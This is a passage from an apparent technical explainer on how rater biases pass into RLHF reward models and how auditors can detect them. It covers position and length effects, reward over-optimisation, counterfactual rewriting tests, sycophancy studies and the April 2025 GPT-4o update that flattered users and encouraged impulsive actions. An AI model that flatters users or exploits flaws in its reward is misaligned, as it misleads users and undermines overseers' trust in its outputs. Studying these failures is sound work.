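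*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under ideal training, any reward model that ranks answers correctly produces a language model better than the starting one, even if the gaps between scores are wrong. Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised still picked the better answer about 80% of the time on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 76% with half of the labels randomised and 53%, which is close to guessing, with all of them randomised.

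Smaller gaps between a reward model's scores can still hamper training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training becomes very slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Shrinking every gap by a quarter has the same effect as making the KL penalty a third stronger. Developers can rescale the scores, but this doesn't fully compensate because raters' slips shrink large gaps more than small ones.

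The order of the answers is safe only if slips are equally common in every comparison. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors typically depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose careful raters prefer answer X to a standard answer C 80% of the time, and answer Y to C 75% of the time. X is dense and technical, so ordinary raters slip on it 20% of the time, compared with 5% for Y. The recorded shares are 68% for X and 72.5% for Y, which puts Y ahead. Each slip is random, but their frequency depends on the text, so the reward model learns to score dense answers lower.

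### Which answer comes first

Suppose answer A deserves a score one point higher than answer B, and raters add half a point to whichever answer they see first. A's lead is then 1.5 points when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so raters choose it 81.8% and 62.2% of the time. If the software randomises the order, the average is 72.0%, compared with 73.1% without the position effect. The lead the reward model learns falls from 1 to 0.94, much as it would if raters made a few random errors. A rater's reluctance to choose the left-hand answer five times in a row averages out in the same way.

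If A always comes first, the effect of position doesn't average out. Raters choose A 81.8% of the time, and the learned lead is 1.5. This could happen if a developer always put a new model's answer on the left. The reward model doesn't receive the position as input, but it can learn to add the extra half point to answers in the new model's style. The effect is smaller when the order is less uneven. If two models are equally good and one comes first 60% of the time, that model gains a lead of about 0.1.

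Nishimori and colleagues proved a more general result, that errors favouring one position are equivalent to random flips. The proof relies on the fact that swapping two answers only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. The result is reassuring only if an answer's position is unrelated to its text. One of their examples of one-sided error is a rater who always favours GPT-4 over an older model. That error is not harmless, because if GPT-4's answers are recognisable, the reward model can learn to score them higher whichever side of the screen they appear on.

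In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference equivalent to a lead of about 0.13 points. Most of the difference came from pairs in which raters thought one answer was only slightly better, as expected if position mainly affects close decisions. The researchers could not tell whether the later answer made a stronger impression or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers. A position effect of this size would do almost no harm if the order was random, but it would exaggerate the lead of stronger models if they tended to come second.

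Some reward models read both answers in a single prompt and then name the better one, so they receive the order of the answers. Such a model can learn directly that raters tend to prefer the second answer. Wang and colleagues trained a model of this kind and added a copy of each pair in reverse order to the training data, partly to reduce this risk.

### Tired raters and long answers

Tired raters who click at random shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, while those who choose whatever looks thorough lead the model to favour length. Suppose half of the labels come from tired raters who add half a point to the longer answer. When two answers are equally good, fresh raters choose the longer one 50% of the time and tired raters choose it 62.2% of the time. The average is 56.1%, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer about 0.25 points higher.

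The reward model then applies this quarter-point bonus to every long answer, although only the tired raters caused it. Assigning pairs to shifts at random doesn't prevent this, because an answer's length is the same whoever judges it. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, though some of them may have had good reasons.

A reward model can also attribute raters' preferences to the wrong feature. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used a dataset that rates answers for truthfulness and instruction-following to simulate a rater who gave instruction-following three times as much weight as truthfulness. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the reward models on data in which one tended to be high when the other was low. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities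 were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the original dataset is 0.63. Length and thoroughness may well be as closely correlated, which would make it hard for a reward model to separate their effects on raters.

### When a shift handles one kind of prompt

Suppose night-shift raters add half a point to reassuring answers and supply half of the labels on every subject. The reward model learns a bonus of about 0.25 for reassurance everywhere. Now suppose half of the prompts are medical and the vendor sends all the medical prompts to the night shift. The reward model learns the full half-point bonus on medical prompts and no bonus elsewhere. The average bonus across the dataset is about the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked only that average would miss the difference.

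Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested an extreme version with HH-RLHF, where separate groups of raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness on different kinds of prompt. They used artificial labels to represent how each group would have judged the other group's prompts, and gave the reward models the goal that each label reflected. When each goal was always paired with the same prompt type in training, accuracy on the swapped pairings was still just below 55%. Accuracy rose as they mixed goals and prompt types in the training data.

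Raters who write their own prompts create this kind of link without anyone planning it. For example, if doctors ask specialist questions and prefer technical answers, the reward model may learn to favour jargon for such questions, even when a patient asks them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests a related problem. A person who writes a prompt based on a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. The paper therefore conjectures that models trained on prompt writers' own votes will flatter users more. The public site compar:IA collects votes from prompt writers, as do chatbot companies when they show their users two answers.

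### From a small shift to a large change in odds

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a partial influence with two numbers. If it shifts the chance of choosing A by δ in a fraction f of the labels, the average share moves by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from affected raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the average rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and A gains a lead of:

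log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

The last stage of training can turn this into a large difference in behaviour. Under the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty (the β of the DPO formula). An extra lead of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.12 / λ). At λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3, so a language model that would otherwise have been equally likely to write either answer writes A 77% of the time when it writes one of the two. At λ = 0.05, the factor is 11.

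The same formula applies to real differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a bias of 0.12 cannot make up for much worse quality. The bias matters when answers are nearly equal in quality. But a capable model can often answer a question equally well in a short or a long form, or in a blunt or a soothing tone, and even a small bias can then make one style dominant.

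Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that their values for f and δ are illustrative. Their hypothesis that distressed raters come to favour emotionally validating answers is untested. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that hypothesis and applies to any influence that pushes labels in a consistent direction.

### How a thousand raters can count as forty-eight

Raters who share an office, a manager and a set of guidelines may make the same mistakes. The design effect is the factor by which correlated judgments reduce the number of effectively independent ones:

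design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ measures how alike judgments within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than judgments from different groups) to 1 (identical). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 raters who each supply one label then provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

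The standard error of a share near 50% rises from 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels to 7.2 points with 48. With 48 labels, an auditor would have little chance of detecting a shift of 3 points.

The expected shift is still f × δ. If a fifth of the raters are each 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the expected share for A rises by 3 points, whether those raters all work in one office or are spread across two hundred offices. Correlation affects only how much the share in a particular dataset is likely to differ from that expectation.

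That matters for training as well as for auditing, because developers train on one dataset. Suppose a vendor has five offices, each with its own habit, and the habits have no common direction. Five habits are too few to cancel out reliably, so the reward model will learn whatever lean remains. A second dataset from five other offices might lean the opposite way. The study of football and juvenile sentences had a similar weakness.

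Nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters, so the figure of 48 is only an example. It also assumes one label per rater, but raters often supply hundreds or thousands, and one rater's labels are likely to resemble each other even more than the labels of two colleagues do.

### When training makes a behaviour more common

The odds formula compares two answers, whereas an auditor usually wants to know how common a behaviour, such as flattery, will become across all answers. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact expression for the ideal trained model. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's score:

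change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(r / λ)) / Z

The covariance measures whether g and exp(r / λ) tend to be high together among the starting model's answers to a prompt. Z, the average of exp(r / λ) over those answers, is always positive, so training makes the behaviour more common whenever the covariance is positive.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.12 to an answer's score, all else being equal. At λ = 0.1, training raises the share of flattering answers to about 45%. If only 1% of answers flattered the user at first, the share would rise to about 3%. Training adds little of a behaviour that the starting model rarely shows, so the same flaw in the labels may be serious for one language model and trivial for another.

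An auditor can predict whether training will make a behaviour more or less common by comparing the average scores of answers with and without it when the penalty is strong, but this comparison can give the wrong answer when the penalty is weak. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are short and all of these score 0. Of the long answers, 90% score −0.2 and the rest score 0.5, so long answers score worse on average. At a penalty strength of λ = 1, training reduces the share of long answers from 50% to 47%. At λ = 0.1, the few long answers that score 0.5 receive so much weight that the share rises to 94%.

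A positive covariance can also arise without rater bias. If the starting model's longer answers are more often correct, training on flawless labels will make answers longer. Longer answers after training are therefore not enough to show that raters were biased.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the condition to the labels. A reward model can learn how to value a behaviour only from pairs in which one answer shows it and the other doesn't. For those pairs, an auditor should average the log-odds of the raters' choices instead of counting how many pairs the behaviour wins. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% reject it in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so flattery gets the lower average score even though it wins most of the pairs. This calculation assumes that the reward model can fit the raters' choices closely.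 In their experiments with public reward models, the measured difference in scores correctly predicted whether selecting high-scoring answers would increase or reduce flattery.

### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Rater artefacts are one source of error in a reward model, and strong optimisation makes all such errors more harmful. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers harder against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this over-optimisation recurs across model sizes and training methods, including DPO.

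More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of labels and K is how far the KL penalty lets the language model move from its starting point. Increasing the number of labels from 100,000 to a million raises √log M by only about 10%. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

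The researchers tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 labels from a large reward model. For each test prompt, they had a language model write 8,192 answers and used the smaller reward models to select among them. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This supports the view that random errors in labels do limited harm, but it doesn't show the same for consistent bias. With more labels, random noise averages out, but the reward model learns a consistent bias more precisely.

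The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which answers it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared artificial reward models that ranked either the best or the worst answers in reverse order. Errors among the best answers caused most of the harm. Results looked acceptable while the language model stayed close to its starting point, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. This is a problem for human labelling because the choice between two very good answers is often close, and a rater's liking for length or a confident tone can most easily decide the label when the choice is close.

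Collecting fresh labels on the trained model's answers and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the gains diminish with each round. Fresh labels can correct errors that the reward model made on unfamiliar text, but not a bias that the raters still have. If the same vendor's tired raters judge every round, the reward model will relearn their bias each time.

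### Artefacts ranked by how readily a reward model learns them

The table ranks artefacts by how large a lead they give one of two equally good answers. Artefacts that have a direction are given a strength of half a point, as in the examples above. The ranking reflects what a reward model can learn from comparisons, but the harm also depends on how common the artefact is and how weak the KL penalty is.

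| Artefact, from most to least learnable | Lead between equally good answers | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| All raters lean towards longer answers | 0.50 | Applies to every prompt |
| One model's answers always come first | 0.50 | The reward model credits that model's style |
| A shift with a lean labels all prompts of one type | 0.50 on those prompts, 0 on others | Hard to see in the overall average |
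| Half of the labels come from tired raters who lean towards longer answers | 0.25 | Applies even to prompts that only fresh raters judged |
| One of two models comes first 60% of the time | 0.10 | Grows with the imbalance |
| A few large teams have habits with no common direction | Depends on chance | May reverse in the next dataset |
| Slips are more common on some kinds of answer | 0 | Can reverse the order of answers close in quality |
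| Raters slip 10% of the time on all answers | 0 | A lead of 1.39 shrinks to 1.05 |
| Raters favour the first answer, in random order | 0 | A lead of 1 shrinks to 0.94 |
| Some raters are harsher than others | 0 | Matters if different raters score single answers |

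## Testing a reward model for biases inherited from raters

A reward model can score any text, so an auditor can change one feature of an answer and measure how far the score moves. This works even when nobody can question the raters or see their logs. The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a feature that raters may have rewarded for the wrong reasons, such as length.
2. Build counterfactual pairs, in which two versions of an answer differ in that feature only.
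3. Score both versions of each answer.
4. Ask careful people to judge the same pairs, and compare their choices with the scores.
5. Check the training data. When only one of two answers had the feature, how often did raters choose it?

The fourth step is necessary because a reward model isn't always wrong to favour a feature. People may favour it too, for good reasons.

### Why the auditor rewrites each answer twice

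In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each answer so that only the chosen feature, such as length, changed. A simpler test would compare the average scores of existing long and short answers. But long answers may also be more accurate or better spelled, so the difference in scores could include the effects of accuracy and spelling as well as length.

Rewriting causes errors of its own, because language models also tidy the text. Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores depended on whether a film review began with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone who compared only those two scores would conclude that the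 reward model penalized opening vowels, even though the spelling had changed too.

The solution was to have GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. This assumption could fail for length if the language model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one. The auditor would then measure the value of the facts as well as the length, so it is worth reading a sample of the pairs.

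When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than the simple comparison suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of measurement. One model, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

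### Five features in four reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test the effects of length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, flattery and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

The researchers prepared 100 questions for each feature. They took the questions for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. For flattery, they generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, first to increase the feature and then to reduce it.

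Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of judges disagree

A good reward model has a miscalibration near zero. Its skew should be close to the judges' skew, which need not be 50%.

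| Feature | Reward models' skew | Judges' skew | Miscalibration | Pairs with unanimous judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 13–15% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Substantial | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% | 32% |
| Flattery | Slightly below the judges' | About 50% | 41% | 22% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from Bharadwaj and colleagues' reported agreement rates, in which a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds.

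The most striking number, 89.5% for structure, is the least worrying, since people chose the structured version about as often. The low miscalibration is only weak evidence that the model is discerning, because if people choose the structured version 90% of the time, a model that always chooses it will disagree with them on only 10% of pairs.

The 60.1% figure for length is not far from the 50% that indifference would produce, but people rejected the longer version two times out of three. The reward models' main fault was therefore failing to penalize padding, more than favoring long answers, which fits the small effects that Reber and colleagues found. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so we can infer little from the result about answers that are longer because they contain more information.

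A coin toss would produce a miscalibration of 50% whatever people preferred, so on jargon and vagueness the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance. For flattery, the overall rates nearly matched, but the reward models and the judges disagreed on two pairs in five. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have missed that disagreement.

The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. On length and flattery, the three judges were unanimous no more often than three coin tosses would be, which is 25% of the time (although the judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer). If 60% of people would prefer the short version of an answer, a majority of three will choose it only 65% of the time, so a reward model that always picked the more popular version would still show a miscalibration of 35%. This noise pulls the judges' skew towards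 50%, so it can't have created the gap on length, but it may account for much of the miscalibration on flattery.

There are two other reasons for caution. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise, and they knew what they were looking for. The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

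Bharadwaj and colleagues had three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judge the same pairs. The models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with these models to avoid flattery would have made the problem worse.

### Looking for the source in the labels

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the answers differed in no other way, these rates would correspond to reward score leads of 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

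When jargon was the main difference between two versions of an answer, judges rejected the jargon-filled one about four times in five. In the training data, where answers also differed in other ways, those with jargon won slightly more than half of the time. Perhaps they were also better informed, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon instead, an easy mistake when two features usually occur together.

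This explanation works less well for length. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the judges' choices, and the judges mostly rejected the longer version. Something other than a simple imbalance must have led the reward models to tolerate padding. Skywork also combines multiple datasets, including OffsetBias, which is designed to counteract known biases, so an imbalance in the collection does not necessarily reflect a habit of human raters.

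### Answers that begin "I am a woman"

Comparing a model before and after training gives stronger evidence that a bias came from the data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for prefix bias, a shift in a reward model's choices caused by a short phrase at the start of a text. Most of their training data came from Reddit forums, where the answer with more upvotes counted as the preferred one.

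One test compared answers with the same answers preceded by "I am a woman." A reward model trained on a legal-advice forum chose the version with the phrase in 98.8% of cases. It also chose "I am a woman." over "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

These percentages measure a preference's consistency, not its size. If a reward model added 0.01 points to every answer that contained a certain phrase, the version with the phrase would win every comparison between otherwise identical answers. Yet a lead of 0.01 corresponds to a rater choosing that version only 50.25% of the time. Skew doesn't measure size either, so an auditor should also report the average difference in score.

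Kumar and colleagues' second measure does reflect the size of the effect, because it weighs the phrase against a real difference between answers. Without an added phrase, the legal-advice model picked the answer with more upvotes 79% of the time. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when "I am a woman." preceded the worse answer, and rose by 9 when it preceded the better one. For a human-resources forum, putting "I am a man." before the better answer and "I am a woman." before the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

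The researchers then tested the underlying language models before any training on preference data. Their biases differed. One favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", for example, and another did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models converged and generally favoured "I am a woman." and "I am black." over the alternatives. This is good evidence that the preference came from the data.

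Commenters who mention who they are may be describing relevant experience, and readers may have upvoted the experience, so the result isn't evidence that Reddit users favour women. The result depended on the kind of text. Reward models trained on the chatbot answers in HH-RLHF gave the highest scores to answers with no prefix, probably because chatbots seldom introduce themselves as a man or a woman. A test phrase that never occurs in the answers a language model writes may reveal a weakness that has no effect on training.

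### Raters and answers that agree with them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's separate effect on the rater's choice.

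Raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs or was truthful. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A preference for explanations would produce the same result, so this comparison doesn't isolate a preference for flattery. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts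 using a similar reward model, so these figures describe answers found by extensive search rather than typical flattering answers.

Newer work suggests that reward models usually score truthful answers higher than answers that agree with a user's mistake, though with many exceptions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

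None of this separates flattery from deserved agreement, since a user who is right should be told so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made the distinction in three datasets of human choices by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user's claim than the one that agreed less.

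| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. They see this as evidence against the simple account that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

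The word "weak" needs some qualification, because many of the pairs are uninformative: both answers agreed with the user equally. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If the answers differed in nothing else, 59% would correspond to a lead of 0.36 points, three times the lead that more than tripled the odds of an answer in the earlier training example. A reward model may also learn to favor agreement with valid claims, and then favor agreement with invalid ones too.

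Chatbot Arena is the clearest case for concern because its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. These voters write their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward flattery more when they judge answers to their own questions. The result doesn't test the conjecture, because the three datasets also differ in their models, instructions and topics. Some categories may contain little more than a hundred pairs, and the −2.3 for Community Alignment could easily be chance.

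### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

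OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

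This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and several things changed at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. So the assessment is evidence that user feedback contributed, but it can't show how much.

The reasons the release went ahead are just as relevant to an audit. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But if users reward flattery when they click the buttons, they will also reward it when they try out the new model, so the trial was open to the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Counterfactual pairs, judged by people with no stake in the conversation, would have provided evidence that did not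 depend on whether users felt flattered.

### When the bias comes from the software

A reward model can also acquire a bias that no rater had. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes an example. Kirin trained a small evaluator on HH-RLHF to read two answers together and predict which one people preferred. The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 95.2%, which should have raised suspicion because large reward models trained on the same dataset reach about 72%.

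In that test, the preferred answer always came first. Kirin reran it and got an accuracy of 94.9%, which fell to 19.2% when he swapped the two answers. In about three quarters of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever answer came first.

The swap test separates the two influences. Let s(A, B) be the evaluator's score when A comes first, with a positive score meaning that it picks the first answer. Then:

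content part = ½ × [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½ × [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Suppose A is the better answer, s(A, B) is 2.0 and s(B, A) is 0.4. Both scores are positive, so the evaluator picks whichever answer comes first. The content part is 0.8, which correctly favours A. The order part is 1.2, which favours the first answer and outweighs the content part when B comes first. In Kirin's evaluator, the order part was also 1.5 times the content part on average. Using the content part alone, the evaluator had an accuracy of 64.7%.

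Kirin had checked the first version for an order effect. He swapped the answers in 100 pairs, saw that the scores moved in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.94), and took this as a good sign. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not detect a constant bonus for the first answer. Testing each pair once in random order would not have been enough either, because the resulting accuracy of about 57% would have understated what the evaluator had learned about content.

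The evaluator's bias toward the first answer could not have come from the raters, because HH-RLHF doesn't record which answer they saw first and Kirin had also randomised the order during training. The bias was largest after the second pass through the data and had disappeared by the fourth, while accuracy on content hardly changed. An auditor who saw only the evaluator's choices, and knew that people sometimes favour the first option, might well have attributed the bias to the raters.

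Another fault in the same project could have been mistaken for rater fatigue. Kirin's software cut long conversations to a fixed length by removing the end, which contains the two answers. The two inputs became identical in 8.1% of one set of test pairs, nearly always for this reason, and the software counted every such pair as an error. To an outsider, raters would have seemed to choose unpredictably in long conversations. Counting identical inputs quickly reveals the problem.

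The swap test applies only to models that read both answers at once, as AI judges do. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the test can't show whether the reward model has learned to favour the style of a language model whose answers raters usually saw first.

### When raters have good reasons

The main objection to all these tests is that raters may choose long or structured answers because such answers help them. A list of steps is easier to follow than a paragraph, and a longer answer may cover a case that the short one missed. The 65.5% rate at which raters chose the structured answer therefore doesn't show that anything went wrong.

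Counterfactual pairs partly answer the objection that a reward model's apparent biases reflect what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people still preferred lists when little else differed, which supports the objection for structure. Training that preference away would move the model further from what people want. But people mostly rejected padding and jargon when the pairs isolated them, so the objection fails for those features.

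This answer depends on the judges, who may have the same habits as the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their judges online and paid them a dollar for a three-to-four-minute task. The judges had to give a reason for each choice, which may have made them read more carefully, but people can think of a reason after choosing. Termignon and colleagues suspect that some voters on compar:IA don't read both answers and go by length, tone or formatting. If the judges do the same, they will confirm the raters' shortcut. Measuring whether a feature helps readers would be more convincing. For instance, an auditor could give some readers the tenant's advice as a list and others the same advice as prose, and see which group can say what to do first and by when.

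An auditor can also check whether the preference appears where it should. If raters like lists because lists are useful, the preference should be stronger for questions that ask for steps than for questions that ask for an opinion. A reward model that adds the same bonus for both kinds of question has probably learned a shortcut. In the data on agreement, Chatbot Arena fails this check, while HH-RLHF partly passes it, with a much larger preference for agreement on valid factual claims than on invalid moral ones.

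Some features are unwanted even if people like them. In the flattery test, people chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models chose it about as often, so comparing the two rates shows no fault. But OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. A developer with such a rule has to test the reward model against it, because the judges' votes only show how much flattery people will accept.

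## Testing raters with repeated and reworded items

Tests with counterfactual pairs use human choices as their standard, so they are only as reliable as the raters. An auditor who can still reach the raters can test them directly by asking the same question twice.

### What a repeat adds to agreement

Comparing a rater's first and second answers to the same questions can separate settled differences of opinion from guesswork, because a rater who guesses will change about half of the choices. Agreement between different raters can't separate the two.

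*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes considering agreement between raters together with each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers. If raters disagree with each other but answer consistently when an item is repeated, they probably hold different views. If their own answers also change, the cause is probably an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work.

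Their own experiment did not confirm this interpretation. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 texts, for example as offensive or not, and labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time and matched each other 66.7% of the time. Two experts then marked texts as ambiguous, straightforward or a matter of opinion, but these marks did not explain either kind of agreement. On one of the four tasks, the experts agreed with each other hardly more often than by chance. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these texts, so crowdworkers would probably repeat their own answers more than 74.2% of the time on ordinary material.

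Few researchers check whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported this check. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. A single rater can be consistent for the same reason.

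### Four ways to ask again

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four checks, each suited to a different fault.

| Check | What the auditor does | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Same item later | Shows the same prompt and answers again | Choosing without an opinion |
| Same meaning, reworded | Changes the wording but not the substance | A preference that depends on phrasing |
| Order swapped | Shows the same two answers in the other order | A position habit or careless reading |
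| Related items | Compares choices that should fit together | No coherent view of the issue |

The first and third checks can interfere with each other. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer will repeat every choice if the order stays the same and reverse every choice if the order is swapped. An auditor should therefore swap the order in about half of the repeats. If raters change their choice in 15% of the unswapped repeats and 25% of the swapped ones, the extra 10 percentage points come from position.

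Rewording needs a similar baseline, because some raters would have changed their answer even with the same wording. The new wording also has to keep the original meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would add a second criterion, so a rater could reasonably answer differently.

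The fourth check, transitivity, can work without repeated items. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this check as an alternative to retesting, which takes time and money. Only two of the eight possible ways to answer the three comparisons are circular, so a rater who clicks at random will look coherent 75% of the time. The check also misses a rater who always picks the longer answer, because those choices are never circular.

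### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before RLHF. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that many people have no real opinion on political issues but politely pick an answer anyway, called a non-attitude. In typical figures from Zaller and Feldman (1992), 45% to 55% of people interviewed twice, six months apart, gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random, a repeat rate of 50% means about 29% have an opinion (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50).

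A person can have an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) re-examined interviews from 1956 to 1960 and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes.

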